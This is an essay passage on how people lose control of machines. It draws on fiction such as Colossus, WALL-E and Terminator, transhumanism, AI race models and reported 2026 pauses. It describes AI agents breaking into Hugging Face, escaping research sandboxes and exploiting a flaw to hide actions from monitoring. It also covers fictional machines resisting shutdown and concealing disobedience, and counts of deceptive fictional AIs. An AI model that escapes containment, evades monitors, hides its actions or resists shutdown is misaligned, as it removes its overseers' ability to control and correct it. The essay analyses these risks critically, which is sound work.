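Max More, a philosopher who helped found the modern transhumanist movement, argues that holding technology back is also dangerous. In a passage quoted in Metanexus' *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, he calls death the greatest evil, because the progress of the species is no use to individuals who rot. Under his "Proactionary Principle" (2004), people should weigh the risks of holding a technology back as carefully as the risks of using it, and those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. On this view, someone who delays a treatment for ageing by ten years is responsible for a great many deaths, even if they only meant to be careful.

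That is a strong reason to develop medicine, but it doesn't support the third premise. Under More's principle, people should also revisit their decisions as evidence comes in. This works for a drug with side effects, but less well for a technology that changes the people who are supposed to do the reconsidering.

Leading transhumanists don't promise to keep human goals fixed. Pilsch quotes More's 1990 definition of transhumanism, which calls for intelligent life to evolve beyond its human form, guided by "life-promoting principles and values". Bostrom goes further in the abstract of *Transhumanist Values*, where he wants people to develop new values "beyond human values". In the paper, he explains that these might be things people would already care about if they could experience them, as someone born deaf might come to love music after an operation. On that account, enhancement helps people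 discover their values instead of replacing them. But it would be hard to tell which had happened, since a person whose values had been replaced would probably also report a discovery.

In *Wrestling with Transhumanism*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argues that transhumanists focus on what individuals could gain and neglect the rest of society. For example, they call for everyone to have access to treatments for ageing but don't ask how those treatments would affect population growth or how the young would support the old. She still takes the subject seriously because she thinks people and their technology have always shaped one another. She recommends science fiction because it includes the complications that transhumanists leave out.

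One of Hayles's examples is Nancy Kress's novella "Beggars in Spain" (1991). A millionaire pays for a daughter, Leisha, who never needs to sleep. His wife unexpectedly has twins, and the other girl is ordinary. Sleepless people like Leisha have more time to study and turn out to live much longer. Ordinary people resent them and pass measures against them. One of Leisha's sleepless friends asks whether she would give money to one beggar, a hundred, or a thousand. He concludes that people with a lot to offer owe nothing to people who can offer nothing back. Leisha eventually decides that help can pass through a whole society without every gift being repaid.

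The story considers the people left out of the argument that enhanced humans would keep the right to decide. Even if Leisha keeps all her original goals, her sister's future depends increasingly on what people like Leisha believe they owe the unenhanced. A defender of merging could reply that everyone should have the technology, as More also hopes. Vaccines and mobile phones did reach most of the world, but they took years, and in a race like the one in *Accelerando*, ownership would be settled within a few years.

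### When every stage approves of the next

Suppose none of these things goes wrong. Nobody is hacked, everybody can afford the technology, and people merge with machines over twenty generations. Each generation is pleased with the next, but the first would be horrified by the last. Has anyone lost control?

Values have always changed like this to some extent. Hanson says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* that people discover in old age that even the world's seemingly deepest values have changed. In Overcoming Bias' *On Value Drift*, he compares the trend to a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction, and sees no obvious limit to how far it could go.

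A random walk is slow, however. If every generation moves one unit, the typical distance from the start after *n* generations is the square root of *n*. Suppose the first generation would regard anything more than 20 units away as monstrous. Random steps would take about 400 generations to get that far, but steps in one direction would take only 20. Competition like that in Bostrom's paper pushes every step in the same direction, and machines can make a generation much shorter than thirty years. A merged society could therefore change as much in a few decades as an ordinary one would in thousands of years.

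Distance alone doesn't make a change bad. In Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker called Katja is happy to change which foods she enjoys but doesn't want to stop caring whether she enjoys her food. Asked for a change that worries her, she suggests AIs that just want to make a profit. The other speaker, Robin, answers that people already want to make a profit. They do, but they also want many other things, and the worry is that only the desire for profit will remain. Hanson himself later has a different worry. According to The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, he fears that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that something more adaptive will replace the present order.

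The approval of later generations can't settle whether people lost control by merging with machines. In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", a possible future self tells the reader how good its life is and asks the reader to choose to become it. The letter may be sincere and even correct, but any patient whom Williamson's humanoids had made happy through brain surgery could write a similar one.

Whether control has been lost depends on whose goals we consider. The last generation has lost nothing, since it does what it wants. Each earlier generation got the next step it chose. The first generation has lost control only if it also had a goal for the distant future, such as descendants who would still love music, and could have achieved it. No past generation could achieve such a goal, and Chin and colleagues' definition doesn't count failing to do the impossible as a loss of control. If technology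 made it possible to fix the values of one's descendants, people who let those values drift would be giving up control they could have had. But fixing them would take that same control away from everyone born later, including those with good reasons to change.

It seems better to judge a gradual change by how each step happens than by how far the last step is from the first. A generation keeps control of a step if it could have refused, if its approval didn't come from the change itself, and if its successors can still turn back. Vergil's improvements fail all three tests. The Dutch patient's choice passes, because his doctors could turn off the current and ask him again. Economics 2.0 fails even if every trader signs up gladly, because those who refuse end up as paupers on Saturn. A slow change that passed at every step could still lead to a result the first generation would hate, but it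 would be hard to say that anyone had taken control from them.

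## Rivalry: why nobody stops in time

In *Accelerando*, people who refuse Economics 2.0 lose their place to those who accept it. Competition can put companies and governments in a similar position, and they may build a machine they know is dangerous because they expect a rival to build one first.

Rivalry can carry a technology through most of the six stages of escalation. Each side adopts the machine in case the other has it, then widens its scope because a machine that does more gives a bigger advantage. Supervision takes time, so the side that checks less moves faster. Eventually neither side can defend itself without its machine, and neither will switch it off while the other's is running. In *R.U.R.*, governments arm the Robots for similar reasons. Everyone involved may understand the danger and even prefer that nobody had the machine.

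### Deterrents without an off switch

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970, the scientist Charles Forbin has built a computer inside the Rocky Mountains to control America's nuclear weapons. Nobody can get in to interfere with it. Forbin has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the burden. He announces Colossus to the world and expects it to make everyone safer, because it has no emotions and he can't take its power back.

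Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian. Both machines ask for a link, and both governments agree. The computers exchange scientific theories faster than anyone can follow, and the alarmed leaders cut the link. Each computer launches a missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot down the incoming one until the link is restored. The leaders give in, but thousands of people die. Forbin and Guardian's designer, Kupri, plan to disable the warheads gradually during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates a warhead in its silo, and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

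In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has a doomsday machine, buried bombs that will go off automatically after any nuclear attack or any attempt to disarm them, making the Earth's surface uninhabitable. The Americans recall their bombers and help the Soviets shoot down those that don't respond, but one has a damaged radio and gets through.

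In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet ambassador says that his government couldn't afford to keep up with the arms race and that a doomsday machine was cheap. His government decided to build one when it heard that the Americans were working on one too, because it feared a "doomsday gap". The American President replies that he never approved one, and the ambassador says the Soviets read about it in the New York Times.

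In both stories, the builders leave out the off switch on purpose. A deterrent is a threat to hit back, but once the enemy has attacked, hitting back saves nobody. A leader who can still call off the retaliation might do so, and an enemy who expects that may risk attacking. If nobody can stop the machine, the enemy can't count on that. But the machine deters only an enemy who knows about it, as Dr. Strangelove, the President's scientific adviser, points out. The Soviets had kept theirs secret because the Premier loves surprises and planned to announce it on Monday.

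The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that a deterrent needs to be certain. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack is worth 10 to the attacker without retaliation and −100 with it. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10/110, or about 9%. A leader who would retaliate one time in five is therefore enough to deter the attack, and can still call off the response to a false alarm. Certainty matters more against an enemy with more to gain. If an unanswered attack were worth 1,000, the chance of retaliation would have to be at least about 91%.

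The strategist Herman Kahn discussed doomsday machines in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) but rejected them because nobody could control one if it failed to deter an attack. The Soviet Union later built a less extreme system, Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and could launch missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic but left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. They kept the system secret, as in *Dr. Strangelove*, so it could have done little to deter the Americans. It may still have helped by giving Soviet leaders less reason to launch at the first warning.

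The rivals in both stories cooperate once the danger is clear. The American and Soviet leaders agree to separate their computers, and the President in *Dr. Strangelove* helps the Soviets destroy American planes. Rivalry led them to build the machines, but their cooperation fails only because they had also sealed the machines and so given up the power to stop them.

### Weapons research on the Moon

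Stanisław Lem finished his satirical novel *Peace on Earth* in 1984, and it came out in Polish in 1987. In it, the great powers sign a treaty that moves all weapons development to the Moon and leaves it to automatic factories. Each country gets a zone there in proportion to its land on Earth. Countries can ship weapons down quickly if war breaks out, so deterrence is supposed to continue. The real Outer Space Treaty of 1967, by contrast, forbids countries to test weapons on the Moon.

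Lem's treaty moves the arms race to the Moon without ending it. Countries give their lunar machines more and more autonomy to spy on neighbouring zones and defend their own. The machines start fighting, and later all communication with the Moon stops. After several expeditions fail, the space traveller Ijon Tichy goes to find out what is happening. He unknowingly brings back dust that evolved from the weapons, much as the flies evolved from earlier machines in *The Invincible*. The dust destroys stored information and ruins technology all over the Earth.

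Nobody in *Peace on Earth* wants machines that people can't stop. The countries lose control because they regulate where the work happens but not how much autonomy the machines have. They also stop seeing the results, so there is less pressure to change course.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how much safety rivals will give up. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

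A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that ability matters more than skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

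The calculation is shortest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of *n* equally careful teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the cut also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, full enmity and a *μ* of 2, *s* is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 20%.

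The next table applies their formulas to two or five teams with full enmity.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 2 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2 | 2 teams, *μ* = 10 | 5 teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

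In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners on safety to catch up. If every team's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Rivals may still have good reason to share some information. The knowledge in the model is about how capable the teams are. Its teams never make promises, so the model doesn't cover inspections, which can reveal whether a rival is keeping a promise to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

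The model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, that precautions always slow a team down, and that each team chooses its safety level once. But precautions can save time, since a company whose systems break down has to stop and repair them. Teams that choose repeatedly can also slow down a little and see whether the others follow.

### When does rushing pay?

A smaller game with invented figures shows why seeing the danger may not be enough. Two rivals each choose to be careful or to rush. The winner gains 10, and each side loses 100 in a disaster. The risk of disaster is 1% if both are careful and *p* if either rushes. Rivals who make the same choice are equally likely to win, and a lone rusher always wins.

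If both are careful, each expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 4. If only one rushes, it expects 10 − 100*p*, while its careful rival can't win and expects −100*p*. If both rush, each expects 5 − 100*p*.

| | *p* = 3% | *p* = 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 4 each | 4 each |
| Only one rushes | 7 for the rusher, −3 for the other | −1 for the rusher, −11 for the other |
| Both rush | 2 each | −6 each |

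When *p* is 3%, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but when both rush, each ends up with 2 instead of 4. The same trap exists for any *p* between 1% and 6%. Below 1%, rushing is also better for the pair.

When the risk is above 6%, neither side wants to rush if the other is careful, so mutual caution is stable. But each still prefers to rush if it expects the other to, because the disaster may happen anyway and rushing at least gives it a chance of the prize. A side should be careful only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above 5/(100*p* − 1), which is one half at a risk of 11% and one fifth at 26%. Greater danger makes caution easier to sustain because each side needs less trust in the other.

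Rivals can also disagree about *p*, and one optimistic side is enough to start a race, even if the better-informed side expects the race to leave it worse off. Suppose *p* is really 11%, but one side believes it is 3% and therefore rushes. The other side knows the real figure but rushes too, because it prefers −6 to −11.

Safety research can backfire for a related reason. If it lowers *p* from 8% to 5%, rushing becomes worthwhile, and two careful rivals who each expected 4 may both rush and each expect 0. The risk of disaster then rises from 1% to 5%, even though the research made rushing safer. Research that also made careful development faster would avoid this problem by reducing what a rusher gains.

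Real rivals have escaped such races when they could check on each other. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They admitted each other's inspectors and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. AI is harder to inspect than missiles, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running safe or dangerous programs.

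### Pauses in 2026

Anthropic faced a choice like this in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This supports the stories' pessimism, because a careful player behaves this way when it expects its rival to rush.

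In July, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

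In motor racing, a caution flag makes all the drivers slow down and forbids overtaking. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood in August to such a flag, but pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During that time, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they used and improved its shutdown systems. A company that sells AI has no reason to lock itself out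 of its own system, as the builders of Colossus did, because the people it wants to impress would not be impressed by a product it can't stop.

The fixes may be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

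These pauses show that a company can stop after a warning, which counts against the stories. They are weaker evidence about rivalry, because a model that escapes can harm OpenAI's own systems and reputation, so the company had good reasons to stop even if it cared only about itself. The risk of such harm makes rushing less attractive, but the game leaves it out.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a general slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and that democracies coordinate on limits before seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators are meant to make promises verifiable, as inspectors did for promises about missiles. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours,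 which is faster than most of the rivals in these stories agree on anything.

However, endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supports the idea but thinks research is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would resemble Lem's treaty, since the most powerful systems would keep developing where outsiders can't see them.

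Governments were less willing than companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump's response that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. These reactions are the clearest support for the stories' pessimism, because each country treated a warning about a shared danger as a contest. The White House did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can't end a race, but it may keep a country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In *Dr. Strangelove*, a telephone call nearly averts catastrophe.

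The best evidence against the pessimists came on 30 November, when Anthropic said it would delay training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to help develop better ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's leaders proposed limits the same day on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

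The delay is partial. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, smaller research projects were continuing and Anthropic had announced two new models on 9 November. The delay also fits the race model, in which a leader that knows it is well ahead can take more precautions. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind. A company ahead by a few months can lose six weeks and stay in front. So the delay shows that a leader will give up part of its lead for safety, which also fits Anthropic's February policy, but it doesn't show that a leader would give up all of it.

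Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race and shouldn't set its pace. That is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but not a reason to reject them, and Amodei himself wants them in law. He proposes an initial legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the one Anthropic has adopted alone. If every company had to wait, none would lose its place by waiting.

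In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that a company that races to lead on safety also makes others race. He adds that evaluators are getting less access than the companies promised, because the companies are protecting commercial secrets. If he is right, the promises are harder to check, and rivals have less reason to trust them.

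*AI 2027* has two endings, which differ in whether the leading company slows down, and Anthropic may soon face a harder version of that decision. Amodei has said the delay will continue past January if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The 2026 pauses haven't shown what a company does when waiting longer means falling behind.

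## How the stories are told: the devices that carry the escalation

The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge at a decision by one committee. A real company would more likely drift towards one or the other through hundreds of smaller decisions, but few people would read a story that covered them all. Writers of very different stories solve this problem with the same few narrative devices. Each device highlights one aspect of how people lose control and omits another.

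### How the trouble starts

In a sudden awakening, a machine is a tool until it becomes conscious, and then it has aims of its own. Skynet in *Terminator 2* is the best-known example. Audiences grasp at once that the operators now face an opponent instead of a faulty computer, but they can easily forget the control people had already handed over. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) sums up the plot of *The Terminator* in a sentence that goes from Skynet's self-awareness to war without mentioning that people had put it in charge of the weapons.

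Many stories also include a warning that the people in charge ignore. In *R.U.R.*, the Humanity League objects to the treatment of the Robots long before they revolt. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes a reformer's demand that "they are to be dealt with like human beings". The device shows that the managers could have known better and had a financial reason not to listen. But Domin is less foolish than he looks in hindsight, because he has heard many such warnings and the audience sees only the one that mattered. He tells Helena that at least a hundred saviours and prophets have visited the factory before her.

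Real warnings are often duller than Helena's. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a computer at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, nobody acted on them, because the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened, the firm's software began placing millions of unwanted orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

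Other writers skip the transition altogether. *The Matrix* (1999) begins after the machines have won, and the rebel leader Morpheus covers the whole war in about a minute, saying that nobody knows which side struck first. This leaves the film free to show life after the loss, but it also leaves out the decisions that people could have made differently. Mahiro Maeda's animated short "The Second Renaissance" (2003) later filled in the missing years. In it, the machines establish a country and ask to join the United Nations, and human governments turn them down and then bomb them.

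### Orders and switches

In the film *WALL-E* (2008), people have left a polluted Earth on a ship steered by an autopilot called AUTO. Centuries earlier, the head of the company that owns the ship decided that nobody could clean up the planet, and told the autopilots to take control and never return. When a living plant turns up, the captain wants to go home and AUTO refuses. The man who gave the order is long dead and left no way to cancel it.

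A reasonable order like this can turn out harmless or disastrous depending on what happens later, even if the machine understands it perfectly. A simple remedy would be to have the order lapse after ten years unless somebody renews it. AUTO would then have had no reason to resist. The film leaves out the upkeep a permanent order needs. In most organisations, staff forget old instructions or replace the equipment that follows them, and few instructions would last seven centuries.

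Fredric Brown's "Answer" has the shortest version of the off switch that fails. When a man reaches for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses it shut. The scene shows that a machine able to foresee a shutdown may act first. Off switches can also fail when the machine doesn't resist. At Knight Capital, staff trying to stop the losses didn't know which software to turn off, and they made the losses worse by removing new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. In "The Machine Stops", people would suffocate if they turned the machine off, so they couldn't use an off switch even if they had one.

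### Who tells the story

Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) begins just after people have won a war against an AI called Archos. A soldier finds the machines' archive of the war and writes it up. In one early incident, a household robot attacks a worker in a frozen yogurt shop, and nobody connects the attack with anything larger at the time.

Reconstructing a catastrophe from records lets the reader see how small events led to it. It also makes those events look easier to spot than they were, because whoever compiled the records left out everything irrelevant. Someone living through those months would have heard about the yogurt shop along with every other accident involving a machine. Readers of *Robopocalypse* also know from the first page that somebody survives to write the book.

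A machine can also tell its own story. The narrator of Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) is a part-organic security robot that a company rents out. It has disabled the module that forced it to obey, and it mostly uses its freedom to watch television serials. It keeps doing its job so that nobody will notice the module is disabled.

The company has lost control of the robot before anything bad happens. This would be hard to show from the point of view of the clients, who see only an obedient guard. Readers come to trust the robot because they can read its thoughts. A real owner would have only its behavior and whatever it chose to write down, which would look much the same if it were planning a murder.

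In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer called VIKI appears as a woman's face made of light. It takes command of a company's household robots and uses them to confine people for their own protection. A single machine that stands for a whole system gives the hero someone to argue with and turns thousands of separate events into one plan that an audience can follow. But the face draws attention away from whoever made the takeover possible by deciding that every household robot should take instructions from one computer.

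A story with a single machine is also easier to end, because somebody can destroy the machine. In *Logan's Run* (1976), a computer runs a sealed city where nobody may live past 30. It questions Logan, gets an answer it can't accept, and explodes. The city then collapses. *Evaluating strong AI interfaces in sci-fi*, from Sci-fi Interfaces, a blog about technology in films, calls this unbelievable.

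Single weak points do exist, however. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines and hospitals depended on those computers and spent days getting them running again. The people in *Logan's Run* walk out into the sunshine, although they have never lived outdoors or grown any food. "The Machine Stops" ends with a similar collapse, and the people of the city die. An ending in which one weakness restores control works only if people can manage without the machine, and *Logan's Run* ends before showing whether they can.

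### A loss with a date and a loss without one

*Terminator 2* gives an exact time for the loss of control. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. The narrator of Forster's "The Machine Stops" identifies no such moment, and comes closest by saying of the Machine that "year by year it was served with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence."

In *Terminator 2*, people give up control before Skynet wakes, but the story teaches viewers to watch for signs of a mind. The danger seems to be in one laboratory, and the heroes seem to need only to destroy it before the machine wakes. The speech that gives the time of the awakening also lists the earlier steps. Computers replace the crews of American bombers and fly them with a perfect record, Congress funds Skynet, and the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. Adoption, wider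 scope and less supervision are all complete by 4 August. If Skynet had never woken but had mistaken a flock of geese for an attack, people would have been just as badly placed to stop it.

Forster's reader learns to watch for slower changes, such as whether complaints still reach anyone who can act on them, or how many people could do the work by hand. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40 people know how to run a town's waterworks manually and that an emergency requires five. If a tenth of them retire or forget how each year and the town trains nobody new, the number falls below five in the twentieth year. The largest yearly loss, of four people, comes in the first year, when it matters least. Nothing happens to the machinery in year twenty, so a guard waiting for it to wake up would miss the problem, though a yearly count of trained staff would have shown it coming for years.

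A gradual loss of control is harder to film than an explosion. *WALL-E* shows it through a row of portraits of the ship's captains, in which each captain is fatter than the last and AUTO is closer behind him.

Stories without a date offer no obvious point at which to stop, and they can make any reliance look like the start of ruin, even though people have long relied on sewers without regret. They are also poor preparation for an emergency that unfolds in hours, as much of the attack on Hugging Face did. But even in *Terminator 2* the choices that mattered came before 2:14 a.m., so Forster's approach still seems the better guide to when people could have acted.

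### Counting the causes

Anyone can find a few stories to support almost any view of fictional machines. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tried counting instead. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI behaves well or badly, and ended up with 824. The model then recalled moments when a machine made a decision. A model also tagged 13,058 moments from 783 of the works with how the machine misbehaved and why.

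| Reason for the bad decision | Meaning | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted directives | Getting an instruction wrong | 14.8% |
| Utilitarian calculation | Harming some to benefit more | 14.6% |
| Conflicting goals | Having aims that get in each other's way | 11.9% |
| Questionable risk assessment | Misjudging a danger | 11.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | Reasoning badly from the facts | 5.9% |
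| Self-preservation | Protecting itself | 5.1% |
| Lack of common sense | Missing what people take for granted | 3.7% |

Malice isn't among the 20 most common reasons. Including the tags for self-interest, self-determination and strategic advantage would raise the figure for self-preservation by less than one percentage point.

These numbers are much less precise than they look. The model worked from memory, not from the works themselves. Its list includes 95 non-fiction books, among them a standard AI textbook, so some of the "characters" are hypothetical shopping programs. The list also includes *Eagle Eye* twice and an irrelevant film about a painter, *The Electrical Life of Louis Wain*. The tags count moments regardless of how much harm they involve, so a cleaning robot that follows a trail of dirt out of its assigned area counts as much as a nuclear attack.

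The tags are also doubtful in stories that readers can check. The model tagged a Robot leader's revolt in *R.U.R.* as misinterpreted directives, although he understands exactly what people want from him and refuses to keep doing it. It gave AUTO the same tag for obeying a plain order not to return to Earth. A better label for AUTO would be an order that outlived its purpose.

Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to itself, but the model recalled it as acting logically to preserve life on the planet. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this error, which bears directly on the main finding. If the model often turns fear into misguided reasoning, the figure for self-preservation is too low.

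With the other figures unchanged, self-preservation would be as common as misinterpreted directives only if the model had missed about two in three self-preservation cases. Even if half of the cases tagged as misinterpreted directives belonged under other tags, that tag would still be more common than self-preservation. The counts are therefore reasonable evidence against the idea that fictional machines usually turn on people out of malice or a wish to survive, though the decimal places are not reliable.

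The tags for how the machines behave help explain why that idea is so common. The most frequent are a lack of empathy, at 18.4%, and deception, at 12%, while violence accounts for only 1.2%. A machine that coldly deceives people looks malicious, whatever its reasons. HAL lies to the astronauts and kills all but one of the crew, and viewers who have seen only the first film have little reason to suspect that he is trying to follow contradictory orders.

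Sermanet and colleagues also compared the decisions of fictional machines with what three human raters thought desirable, using 51 questions drawn from six works, including *2001*, *R.U.R.* and *WALL-E*. The decisions matched the raters' judgement 21.2% of the time, while guessing would have matched it about half the time. The sample is tiny, and the result is unsurprising for plots that depend on a machine making the wrong choice.

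### Other counts and other countries

In an earlier paper, *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) write that most shows about AI failure follow the pattern of *The Terminator*, in which a huge AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity, though they give no count. This seems to contradict the tags, but both could be right, because the paper describes what the machine does and the tags describe why it does it. The variations they mention include Colossus, VIKI and Williamson's humanoids, all of which imprison people to end conflict, not out of malice.

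Two studies that sorted fictional AI into types found that it is often a system rather than a character. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used text-analysis software on summaries of 113 films and identified four types, based on whether the AI is an individual or a system and whether it works for or against humanity. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) sorted 115 fictional AIs into human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. Someone who pictures only robots and villains will overlook systems, which are the source of all the danger in Forster's story.

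Screen stories also leave out many things that worry specialists. Sci-fi Interfaces (2018) compared the lessons of AI films and television shows with the recommendations in published statements about AI, and found that the stories reflect 22 of the recommendations and omit 27. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) also lists 12 lessons from the stories that match no concern of AI professionals. The first two are about whether an AI could be a legal person, a question the blog set aside because human-level AI was "still a long way off", though that reason has weakened since.

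*Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) examined 121 mentions of fictional robots in research papers and found that most were neutral or hopeful, so computing researchers don't seem fixated on killer robots.

Most of these studies lean towards American and other English-language stories, which partly reflects what people watch. Peiro and colleagues cite an industry report that found American films have 69% of the European market, while films from India and China sell enormous numbers of tickets but mostly at home. The skew may be worse in *SciFi-Benchmark*, because a language model is likely to have learned most about the works that people have written most about in English.

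Japanese fiction includes bleak stories about intelligent machines, although the usual contrast, which the Royal Society also draws, is between fearful Western stories and friendly Japanese ones. Osamu Tezuka created Astro Boy, probably the most famous of Japan's many friendly robots, but the "Future" volume of his manga *Phoenix* (1967–68) is as bleak as anything in *Colossus*. In it, people live in five underground cities and leave the important decisions to computers. Two of the computers disagree, and the resulting nuclear war destroys all five cities.

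Indian cinema doesn't fit a simple contrast either. In the Malayalam comedy *Android Kunjappan Version 5.25* (2019), a son working abroad sends a robot to look after his stubborn father in a Kerala village, and the old man grows attached to it. The film raises the fear that Cave and Dihal call alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to one another, but its story starts with a family struggling to care for an ageing parent rather than with a laboratory or an army.

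Broader evidence on non-Western stories is thin. Osawa and colleagues chose their examples with seven experts from Japan's main association of science fiction writers, but the experts covered both Japanese and foreign works. The results therefore reflect which stories Japanese specialists consider important and can't establish how Japanese fiction as a whole differs from American fiction.

Shinichi Hoshi's Japanese book *Voice Net* (1970) does without several of the devices common in Western films. It is set in an apartment block where the telephone network sells goods, plays music and gives private advice. Early on, a shopkeeper on the ground floor answers the phone, and a voice tells him that a robber is about to come in. He has no robot to fight and no central computer to blow up, and he can't easily stop answering the telephone.

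## What a story can and cannot show about real risk

Sermanet and colleagues counted thousands of bad decisions by fictional machines, but nobody can use such a count to estimate how often real machines will go wrong, because writers made up every one of those decisions, usually to serve the plot. Stories can still teach people something about real risk, but not how likely it is.

### Evidence that somebody invented

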